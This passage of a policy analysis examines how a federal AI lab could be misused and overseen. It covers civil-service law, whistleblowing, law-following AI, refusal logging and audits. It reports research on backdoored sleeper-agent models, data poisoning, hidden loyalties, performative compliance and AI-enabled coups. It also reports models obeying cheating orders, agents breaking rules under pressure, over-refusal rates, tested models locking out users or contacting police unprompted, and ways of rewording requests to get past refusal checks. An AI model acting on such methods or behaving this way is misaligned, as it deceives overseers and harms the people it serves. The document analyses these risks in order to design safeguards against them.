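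Most of the lab's senior staff could end up in the category. Bednar found epidemiologists and health scientists on the June list and could not tell what policy work they did. Several lawsuits challenge the whole scheme. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress meant the exclusion to cover political appointees, not career staff.

### What *Slaughter* left open

Bednar points out that in earlier cases the Supreme Court usually said it was not deciding the fate of career civil servants. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote of the president's "subordinates" and did not say this. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, called the wording "extraordinarily broad" in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expands Trump’s power over the federal bureaucracy*.

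Bednar still thinks the narrow reading is the right one. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, described the holding as about principal officers, such as the FTC's commissioners. The Court also did not overrule *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which allows Congress to protect inferior officers whom department heads appoint. Members of Congress made a similar argument in the immigration judges' case, according to *Federal Workforce Caucus Co Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*, from Senator Van Hollen's office.

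A lab engineer deciding whether to refuse an order can't rely on a legal argument that courts may accept in three years. Even an employee who wins may have little to return to. Bednar cites a judge who found that the government had unlawfully fired thousands of probationary workers but declined to reinstate them, because they had moved on and many of their posts no longer existed.

### Laws for AI workers

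In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill written for the AI industry. It would protect people who report security weaknesses in AI systems, breaches of federal law during AI development or use, or serious dangers to the public. Workers who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, ask for a jury trial. The bill would also stop employers from making staff sign these rights away. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

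The bill was drafted for private companies. It defines an employer as a "person" in commerce, and courts presume that "person" does not include the federal government. The bill would probably cover a contractor running the lab, and perhaps a government-chartered corporation, but not an agency.

Two California laws protect some workers, but neither would help a civil servant at the lab, because a state cannot regulate a federal agency without Congress's consent. The first, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so compiling a file on a journalist would not count. The second protects workers who refuse to break the law.

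### How often has it worked?

Walters, the IRS commissioner who locked Nixon's list in his safe, stopped the audits. The officer who reported the Ukraine call probably succeeded too. In March 2004, officials also forced a change to President Bush's secret NSA surveillance programme. Acting Attorney General James Comey refused to certify that part of it was lawful, but Bush renewed it anyway. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials then prepared to resign together, eight months before an election, and Bush suspended the collection of internet records they objected to. The collection resumed four months later with a judge's approval.

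The record since 2025 is worse. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the senior career official at the Treasury, refused to give the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting team, access to the government's payment system. The Treasury put him on leave, he retired, and the team got access within days.

The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the civil service, gave 20 people linked to DOGE access to at least 14 systems. Nearly all had administrators' rights, while the agency temporarily cut off its own database administrators, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*. Judge Denise Cote ruled the access unlawful in October 2026, about 20 months after the lawsuit began. Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law* reports that the agency could fulfil new access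 requests within minutes. The agency's own review found no sign that anyone had copied the plaintiffs' data out of its systems. Managers at an AI lab could likewise remove access from engineers who might object, without asking them to do anything unlawful.

In February 2025 Emil Bove, a senior Justice Department official, ordered prosecutors to drop bribery charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. The acting chief prosecutor in Manhattan, Danielle Sassoon, and several others resigned, according to Barrett, in *Senate, rejecting whistleblower alarms, confirms Bove to Appeals Court*. The next day, other lawyers filed the request to dismiss the case. The resignations still drew attention to Bove's reason, that the charges hindered Adams's help with immigration enforcement. The judge dismissed the case permanently, so the government could not pressure the mayor by threatening to refile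 the charges.

A former department lawyer, Erez Reuveni, then said that Bove had told subordinates they might ignore court orders, which Bove denied. Polantz and Grayer (2025) report in *Republican senators confirm former Trump lawyer to lifetime judgeship* that three whistleblowers in all gave the Senate material on Bove, and that one provided a recording of a meeting. The Senate confirmed Bove as an appeals judge by 50 votes to 49.

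In three of these six episodes, counting the surveillance dispute and leaving out the personnel data, refusal or disclosure stopped the act or changed it for a time. The sample is small, and it is skewed because successful quiet refusals and quiet compliance go unreported. All three successes had political leverage behind them. Walters had the treasury secretary's backing, Comey's group could have damaged a president before an election, and the Ukraine complaint reached a House that the other party controlled. In 2025, by contrast, the president had willing replacements and a friendly Congress.

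### Secrecy and loyalty in a small team

Training a secretly loyal model (case D) would take few people. Suppose 12 engineers know about the training run and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If screening for loyalty lowers each person's chance to 2%, the chance of a report falls to about 22%. If managers also use secrecy rules so that only four people know, it falls to about 8%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a president would care more about hiring than dismissals.

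Some screening has already started. Since 2025 more than 70,000 federal job postings have asked applicants how they would advance the president's orders and priorities, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*. In September 2026 a judge ordered the government to stop asking but let agencies use the answers they already had. Four days later the question was still in at least 38 job advertisements, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Defies Judge Over ‘Loyalty’ Test for New Goons*. One of them, for an intelligence office, required all applicants to answer. The administration says nobody formally scores the answers.

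Secrecy weakens the engineers' legal position too. A 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, stops the Merit Systems Protection Board from reviewing whether an agency had good reasons to revoke a security clearance. The lab could revoke an engineer's clearance and then dismiss them for lacking one. A later law forbids revoking a clearance as a reprisal, but appeals stay mostly within the executive branch.

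Giving classified information to the press is a crime, and using the official channels first does not guarantee safety. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, took his objections to a surveillance programme to his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff before he spoke to a reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with offences carrying up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but he had lost his career and was working in an Apple shop.

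Congress could let the lab's staff take classified concerns to the intelligence committees without the agency head's permission, and bar the lab from revoking a clearance until an outside judge had reviewed the reasons. It could also set a minimum number of people who must see the data and code for each training run, including some from another agency. This would make a secret harder to keep, but it would give foreign spies more people to recruit. It would help less once the lab's own models could do work that staff had refused.

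## Could the AI system itself be required to refuse?

Staff can stop a misuse only if the lab needs them to carry it out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end that dependence. Leaders who wanted to seize or keep power illegally have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and sometimes enough of them refused to make the attempt fail. A leader with capable AI systems could use those systems instead. The paper warns about systems that openly obey one leader, systems with a secret loyalty, and a small group having sole access to the best systems. All three could arise in a federal AI lab.

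In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) add that an official who breaks the law may fear prison or a lawsuit, whereas an AI system has no such fear. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the staff believed the note, and the state may be immune.

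"Law-Following AI" proposes building AI systems that refuse instructions to break the law, whoever gives them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their user. In one scenario, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, an order a soldier would have had a duty to disobey. The agents hack the rival's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

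### Which laws, and whose reading of them?

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers injuries to other people, rather than wanting every system to follow every law. That list would stop the bus attack, but it fits the four test cases poorly. In cases A and D, existing statutes would give the system the same weak basis for refusing that they give the lab's engineers. Congress would need to include its own ban on misusing the lab among the laws the system must follow.

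The system also needs a way to decide what a law means. If it relied on its own reasoning, it might reach an odd conclusion and apply it everywhere at once. Following the attorney general's opinions would match the rule for federal employees under Executive Order 14215, but one memo from a presidential appointee could be enough to make the system comply. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the system predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, because none of these makes an act lawful.

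Predicting how a court would rule works badly where courts seldom rule, and many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a judge. The senator with a secret file might never get into court, so the system would have few precedents to go on. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) compares a model in this position to a judge who finds that earlier cases support several readings equally well. The model, like the judge, would then have to choose by principle or policy.

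A court-based rule also gives a lot of power to whichever court rules first, because one trial judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every copy of the system overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country.

### How certain must it be, and what should it do?

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a law-following system may sometimes take a legal risk, since nobody obeys every law perfectly and many legal questions are uncertain. If unlawful requests are rare, most of the requests a system refuses could be lawful, even if it seldom makes mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the lab receives 100,000 requests a year, 100 of them unlawful, and that the system refuses 95% of the unlawful requests and 2% of the lawful ones. It would block 95 unlawful requests and 1,998 lawful ones, so about 95% of its refusals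 would be mistakes.

Staff who met that many false alarms would soon demand an override and use it without much thought. A firm refusal therefore makes most sense for a short list of acts that Congress has described concretely, such as writing messages to selected voters about a candidate. In less certain cases, the system could warn the user and wait for a lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect law-following systems to consult human lawyers in some situations, though doing so for every legal question would make the systems very slow.

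Reporting the user is more drastic than refusing. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described tests in which Claude Opus 4 found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When testers had also given it command-line access and told it to take initiative, it often locked users out or emailed journalists and police. A model that misread the evidence could do great damage this way, and at a classified lab it could expose secrets. In principles published in January 2026, Anthropic told its models to rule out unauthorised reporting to outsiders for now and to decline as a conscientious objector would.

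Congress could get much of the benefit of reporting without relying on the model's judgement. It could require the lab's machines to automatically copy every refusal, with the request that caused it, to an inspector general. If someone asked for a file on a journalist, was refused and tried again, the inspector general would already have a record of the first request.

### How developers make a model refuse

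Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing. At that stage it has not been trained to refuse anything, and as Caputo explains, the most likely continuation of a request for a dangerous recipe may be the recipe. Developers then train it further to give other answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

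Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, replaces many of those human comparisons with written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and the results guide another round of training. O'Keefe and colleagues quote one of Anthropic's 2023 principles, which favoured the answer "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity".

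Developers also put filters around the finished model, separate programs that read requests and answers and block some of them. The organisation running the model can add its own standing instructions. Filters and instructions are easy to update after a new law or ruling, but the operator can also switch them off. Behaviour learned in training is harder to remove because it is part of the weights.

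Both leading American developers have published rules on the abuse of power. Anthropic's 2026 principles forbid its models to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy, even if Anthropic makes the request. They compare the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. They also tell the model to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains subject to courts and elections, and acts openly.

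In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models behave, instructed them to "comply with applicable laws". By the end of that year, OpenAI had added that nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

These rules would cover cases A and B fairly well if a government lab adopted them. Case C is closer to ordinary corruption than to a seizure of power, so the rule about obeying the law would matter more there. Anthropic limited its 2026 principles to the models it offers for general use, and said some specialised models do not fully fit them. A model built for the government could be one of those.

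### Do models refuse in practice?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) compared people and models given the same improper instructions. In one task, some participants wrote instructions for an agent, either another person or a language model, that reported the results of die rolls. Higher reported numbers earned more money. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed in roughly 25 to 40% of cases across the experiments, and most of the models obeyed in roughly 60 to 95%. Explicit bans on the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' obedience but usually did not end it.

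Cheating at dice is far less serious than spying on a senator, and the models were from 2023 and 2024. But the experiment directly tests the concern about replacing people with AI. Many of the people refused without any legal protection or training, simply because someone had asked them to lie.

Pressure to perform can also lead models to break rules without an improper order. A benchmark that Li and colleagues published in December 2025 tested 12 newer models in 40 office-like scenarios. In each, an agent had to meet a performance target while respecting legal, ethical or safety rules. Some versions told the agent to get a result that required breaking a rule, and others only rewarded it for meeting the target. In the first published results, the share of scenarios with violations ranged from 1.3% for the best model to 71.4% for the worst, and was between 30% and 50% for nine of the 12.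 Several models later recognised their own actions as wrong when asked to assess them.

The spread in scores between models may be the most useful finding, because it suggests that careful training makes a large difference. A president who wanted a compliant model could also choose a developer whose model scored badly.

Developers also measure how often models refuse plainly harmful requests. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, which refused 85 to 99% of the requests it should have refused, depending on the test. It answered only 71 to 85% of the harmless requests in comparable tests. Those requests probably resembled forbidden ones, so the model would wrongly refuse a smaller share of everyday requests.

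A better test for the lab would put a model inside a government office with a classified file and a plausible cover story, which none of these experiments did.

### Anthropic's limits and the Defense Department's demands

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a developer could hold the government to limits on how it used the developer's AI. The Defense Department had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in 2025, and its staff used Claude on classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use." Anthropic accepted most military work but insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

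The department answered that it had no intention of breaking the law and that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This is very close to case A, and it shows a limit of law-following AI, since a system that only obeyed the law would compile any profile the law allowed.

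On 27 February, about an hour before the department's deadline for Anthropic to accept its terms, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the classified networks. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, and after criticism it strengthened the wording within days.

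Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another statute while it considered the case. Judge Lin also said that the department was free to stop using Claude and buy a more permissive product.

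A court could protect a company from punishment for setting limits, but the government could still go to a competitor. The limits also depended on the developer being a separate company, with its own lawyers and a right to free speech. If the government owned the developer, there would be no contract to renegotiate. A new director could rewrite the model's principles, order new training and turn off the filters, possibly without anyone outside the lab knowing.

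The department's complaint has some merit, because Anthropic is not elected. The complaint would not apply to limits that Congress wrote into the law creating the lab.

That law would have to cover every version of the model, because an unrestricted research copy at the lab would be the obvious tool for any of the four misuses. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note that developers use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, perhaps with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. They add that many of the concerns would remain if a government partly nationalised the companies. They recommend written rules on which employees may use internal systems and for what, and a board to oversee these decisions.

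### Ways around a refusal

Anyone who controls a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. A requirement to refuse is therefore only as strong as the rules about who may change the model, such as a rule that splits the keys among several people.

Users can also look for wording that the model accepts. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this danger formally. One government sets up an automated check that passes or flags each proposed action, many of which are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. A later government inherits the check and can study which actions pass. Peterson finds that once a system deters blatant violations, making it both easier to audit and more standardised can raise the risk, because dishonest insiders can more easily learn what will pass. In his example, an executive turns a regulator against political opponents by revising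 each case until it passes. In a traditional agency, the executive would have had to persuade many officials, any of whom might object or leak.

A user could get a forbidden request accepted by trying repeatedly. If the system wrongly accepts 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who learns from each refusal could have a higher chance. The lab could lock a request after two or three refusals until someone outside the user's office had reviewed it.

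The system also has to rely on what users tell it. In case C, a court filing names the parties, so the system could easily see that the president was suing as a private citizen. In case B, the request might describe the recipients without mentioning that they all belong to one political party. In case A, an FBI official could attach a false account of an investigation, which the system couldn't check without access to the court's records. A judge who reads a false surveillance application has the same problem.

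The system cannot refuse in case D, because the people training it decide what it will refuse. A secret loyalty could also stay inactive until a particular person or situation appeared. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and in some cases it taught the model to hide it better.

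It is possible to detect a model's hidden goal with enough access. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods such as searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. An outside auditor of the lab would need the kind of access the successful teams had. The result is only mildly encouraging, since the teams knew there was something to find.

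Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal side of law-following AI is workable, because some legal systems already impose duties on entities that are not full legal persons. But she doubts that training can make a model's obedience to the law last. A model might pass its tests through what she calls "performative compliance" and behave differently when oversight weakens, so she recommends monitoring models after they enter service as well as testing them beforehand.

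### Testing the model and proving which version is running

O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to test each system before using it in sensitive work, and to reject any that scores below a set minimum. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) stresses that the tests should include instructions to break the law. For the federal lab, an outside body could write scenarios based on the four cases and keep them secret, so that the lab could not train the model to pass them. The outside body would also need to repeat the tests after every update.

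A test is useful only if the tested model is the one that agencies later use. The testers could compute a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. Before each session, a secure chip in the lab's machines would check the loaded model's fingerprint and sign a statement that outsiders could verify. O'Keefe and colleagues go further and propose chips that would run only certified systems. Congress could require the government to use such chips.

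This would expose a crude attempt to swap in a retrained model, but not a loyalty already in the approved version, and an agency could run an uncertified copy on ordinary chips. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could set aside official decisions from systems without the required safeguards. That might help someone who lost a federal grant because of a model's loyalty, since she could challenge the missing certificate without proving that loyalty. It would do little for a journalist on whom the government keeps a secret file, because there would be no official decision to set aside.

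Scholars working on these ideas are far from agreement. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that more than forty experts in law, computing and related fields discussed them over three days, and that individual participants may disagree with much of what it records.

### Can a machine say no to the president?

The president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and a law-following AI system would sometimes reject them. O'Keefe and colleagues list this constitutional problem among their open questions. A president's lawyers would say that this arrangement is worse than the one the Supreme Court struck down in *Slaughter*, because the president could at least argue with an independent commissioner, and voters could learn the commissioner's name. On this view, Congress would be giving software, and the engineers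 who trained it, a veto over the president.

The best reply is that a system that refuses a task exercises no power of its own. It issues no orders, and the president can still give the task to people if the law allows it. Congress decides which tools to pay for, and few would argue that a president has a constitutional right to every software feature he wants. If Congress can specify how the lab trains military models, it can probably also require that those models refuse certain tasks.

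This reply works best for bans on acts the president has no constitutional power to order, such as using the lab for a family lawsuit or election messages. It weakens as the lab becomes essential. If AI systems did most of the military's planning, a refusal in the middle of a war could decide the outcome, and the option of using people instead would be of little help to the president. Courts would be much more likely to see such a refusal as interference with command of the armed forces.

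Congress could reduce the risk by having the system refuse only a short list of forbidden acts and leave every other legal dispute to people. It could also let the government ask a judge to lift a mistaken refusal within hours. A court would then make the final decision on what the law means, as it does when a human official refuses an order.

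## What could an inspector general or outside auditor find out?

Model refusals, logs of those refusals and chips that certify which model is running all produce evidence, but someone outside the lab's management has to review it. The obvious candidate is an inspector general, who works inside an agency but reports to both its head and Congress. Federal law provides for more than 70 of these posts, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. The president fills 36 of them with the Senate's consent.

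### What the Inspector General Act allows

Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, an inspector general can see all the agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders, such as a contractor that runs the lab. In 2015 Justice Department lawyers concluded that secrecy laws let the FBI withhold some material from the department's inspector general, including wiretap records. Congress changed the rule in 2016, so a secrecy law now limits an inspector general's access only if Congress expressly wrote that limit into it.

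The agency's head supervises the inspector general but normally can't forbid an audit or a subpoena. The inspector general writes a report twice a year, and the head must send it to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but may not change the text. If the inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head must send that report to Congress within seven days.

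The rules are weaker at the agencies most likely to house a frontier AI lab. The defense secretary can stop an audit that needs access to operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, if stopping it is necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must give reasons. The heads of the Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments and the CIA have similar powers, which they have seldom used. In 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno held back for several months an inspector general's report on alleged links between the CIA, Nicaraguan rebels and cocaine dealers.

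In case A, the defense secretary could easily shield a lab inside the Pentagon from an audit, because the White House would already be calling the files on reporters a counterintelligence matter. Congress would learn that the secretary had stopped an audit, but perhaps little about its subject. The act gives the energy secretary no such power, which is one reason to put the lab in the Department of Energy.

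### The dismissals of January 2025

In 2020 President Trump fired two inspectors general, including Michael Atkinson, who had handled the Ukraine complaint, and told Congress only that he had lost confidence in them. Congress tightened the rule on removals in 2022, and a president must now give it 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", as quoted by Law & Crime.

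On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet departments, without notifying Congress. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. Government Executive (2025) reports that the White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

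Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had violated the act, but she did not reinstate anyone because he could give notice, wait 30 days and fire them again. She held that losing a month of work "is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)). She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, updated on 22 July 2026, lists no appeal. By then the judge had told both sides to prepare for a final ruling.

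Judge Reyes was weighing the harm to the officials who had sued. At an AI lab, the 30-day notice period would matter more to Congress, which could use it to secure evidence. A stronger rule would require the inspector general to give all working papers to an office outside the executive branch on the day the notice arrived.

*Slaughter* did not directly weaken inspectors general's protections, because the 1978 act never limited the president's reasons for firing them. But it does rule out the obvious fix of adding such a limit. Eric Soskin, a former transportation inspector general who was among those fired, had already argued in support of the government that none of the exceptions to the president's removal power applied (Soskin (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*). The notice rule is easier to defend, since the president can be required to explain a dismissal and still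 be free to make it. The 30-day wait is more open to challenge, because the government maintains that the president need not wait at all. As with the ban on misuse, Congress should put the duty to explain and the duty to wait in separate sections.

A pending case about the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board may show how far the rule reaches. The board reviews counterterrorism programmes and gives advice, but it can't punish anyone. The president fired two Democratic members, and on 17 November 2026 their lawyer told an appeals court that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

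### Weakening an office without firing anyone

Inspectors general face dangers besides dismissal. Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*, which relies partly on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes something very close to case A. Pulte heads the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Fannie Mae's ethics staff looked into complaints that senior officials had told employees to open the mortgage files of Letitia James, New York's attorney general. The matter reached the agency's acting inspector general, Joe Allen, who sent a report to the federal prosecutors then pursuing James, partly because it might help her defence.

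An internal watchdog found the problem and passed it on. Allen was then asked to step down, and about a dozen people in Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations unit lost their jobs. In 2026 Pulte moved to cut the inspector general's budget by more than 60%. The office's staff told Congress that the office would have to shed 70 to 80% of its employees and end essentially all criminal investigations. Talking Points Memo reads the cut as retaliation.

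In September 2025, the council that trains inspectors general and investigates complaints against them told Congress that the White House budget office would release none of the council's money for the coming year, although the money was available (CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*). The council survived, and a year later some of its former leaders were proposing reforms to it (Newhouse 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*).

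Vacancies weaken the offices too. CREW found more than 55% of the presidentially appointed posts empty, and Miller told the Senate's small business committee that the share was above 75% as of October. Since 2022, the office's deputy has normally filled in when a post is vacant, and the president may choose a different substitute only from senior staff of the inspectors general. That prevents the White House from installing an aide as the substitute, but the next permanent appointee can still be a loyalist. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that Cheryl Mason, the replacement at the Department of Veterans Affairs, cut whole sections on the loss of primary care doctors from at least one report before its release. Her staff thought the sections belonged there, but she disagreed.

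The president's complaint that some inspectors general abuse their position is plausible but hard for outsiders to judge. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) found that the committee policing inspectors general received 16,245 complaints in four and a half years, took up 460 cases and completed 15 investigation reports. Those numbers could mean that most complaints had no merit or that the committee rarely examines them closely.

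### What an audit of the lab would have to examine

Auditors ordinarily check payments and interview staff. These methods would reveal little about how a frontier AI lab is used, because compiling a file on a senator there costs a few cents and may involve only one person.

| What the auditor needs | What it could show | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Use logs | Who asked for what, and which databases the system opened | A, B, C |
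| System instructions and filter settings | Standing orders to favour a party, or an account that skips the filters | A, B, C and a crude version of D |
| Records of training data and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | Examples that teach loyalty to a person, and who added them | D |
| Test access to the model | Whether it treats some users or subjects differently | D, and whether it refuses A to C |
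| A count of computing time | Large training runs missing from the records | D, if the run was large |
| Staff who can read all this | Nothing by themselves, but the other items are useless without them | All |

**Usage logs** are the best evidence in three of the four cases. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases of employees deliberately misusing its surveillance systems since 2003. On his first day with access, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and a review of the logs caught him four days later. But he was acting alone, and if the agency's director had ordered the search, the director's own staff would have reviewed the logs.

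The lab's log therefore has to reveal tampering, usually by chaining its entries together. The machine computes a short code from each new entry and the code before it. A toy version multiplies the last code by 10, adds the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the entries are 12, 45 and 30, the codes are 12, 68 and 31. If someone later changes the 45 to 44, the final code becomes 21 instead of 31, and if they delete that entry, it becomes 53. A forger could easily beat the toy version, but real systems use codes so long that nobody knows how to find a different entry that gives the same result.

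Someone who controlled the whole log could still rewrite it and recompute every code. To guard against this, the lab would send the latest code every hour to several outsiders, such as a court and the leaders of both parties in Congress. They couldn't learn anything about the entries from the code. The lab would also need a second copy of the log elsewhere, since a broken chain proves that something is missing but can't be used to restore it.

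Such a log can show that nobody altered what the machines recorded, but not that they recorded everything, so the machines should not answer until they have written the entry. Use of a copy of the model on other computers would not appear in the log.

**Counting computing time** helps with that problem only for big jobs. Suppose the lab has 50,000 AI chips, which supply 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for all but 2%. That leaves 720,000 chip-hours unexplained. Retraining an existing model on 1,000 chips for a week takes 168,000 chip-hours, so the unexplained time could include four such runs. Producing the files, messages and legal drafts in cases A to C would take far too little computing time to notice.

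**Training records** offer the best chance of detection in case D, although the bad examples may be few. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden trigger, whether the model was small or many times larger. The trigger only made the model produce gibberish, so instilling loyalty to a person might take more documents. If 250 in a million examples were bad, an auditor who read 2,000 at random would have a 39% chance of reading at least one, and an auditor who read 10,000 would have a 92% chance. The auditor might still not recognise it, because a document that praises the president's judgement could look like ordinary news.

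*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes a standard "Model and System Dossier" that would cover part of this list. The dossier would record the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system that an agency uses for an action, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. This would give an auditor a good starting point for the version history. But the dossier is built around official decisions that somebody can challenge, and a secret file on a journalist involves no such decision.

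### How much can federal auditors do now?

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Caputo. Most audits so far have checked whether such lists are accurate. In December 2023 GAO, Congress's auditor, looked at 23 agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, and 15 had given incomplete or inaccurate data. A 2021 GAO report is more worrying for case A. Of 14 agencies whose officers used facial recognition systems belonging to others, such as states or private companies, 13 did not track which systems their employees were using.

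In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general found that some military units and contractors working on AI had not consistently applied basic security controls, such as strong passwords. Such findings are relevant to the risk of model weights being stolen. None of these audits tested a model for hidden behaviour or searched its training data, as case D would require.

Audits of sensitive subjects can also be slow. As of November 2025, the Social Security Administration's inspector general had still not reported on access to sensitive data by DOGE, the president's cost-cutting team (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2025).

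Finding the staff would be difficult, because AI companies pay experienced engineers several times what the government can. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* warns that the president's budget proposal would shrink the inspector general workforce by 27%. It adds that the administration could make these cuts through layoffs, buyouts and unfilled posts even if Congress maintained funding.

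Auditors could use AI systems to read millions of log entries, as Caputo expects overseers to do with large records. But they should not use the lab's own model, because in case D it might miss what its builders wanted to hide.

### Auditors the president cannot easily dismiss

GAO has the strongest protection from the president. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. But the president nominates the comptroller general, from names that a congressional commission suggests. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, so President Trump can nominate Dodaro's successor.

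GAO's weakness is getting records. It has a legal right to agency records and can sue for them, unless they concern activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy policy group. A judge dismissed the case because the comptroller general had suffered no personal injury, and GAO did not appeal. Congress confirmed in 2017 that GAO may sue, but a court could dismiss another suit for the same reason. Congress would do better to have the lab's computers send logs to GAO automatically than to give GAO another right to request records.

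Congress could also create a specialised body to oversee the lab. Its Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 staff in its last years, advised it on technical questions from 1972 to 1995. A successor could station engineers permanently inside the lab. Congressional leaders should choose its head, because a president may claim the right to fire officials appointed by a president. President Trump claimed that right in May 2025 when he fired the Librarian of Congress.

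The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an example of what resident inspectors can achieve without the power to block anything. Since 1988 it has reviewed safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites. It can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what the board could see, and Congress responded the following year by strengthening the board's right of access. The president appoints the board's members and, after *Slaughter*, can probably fire them.

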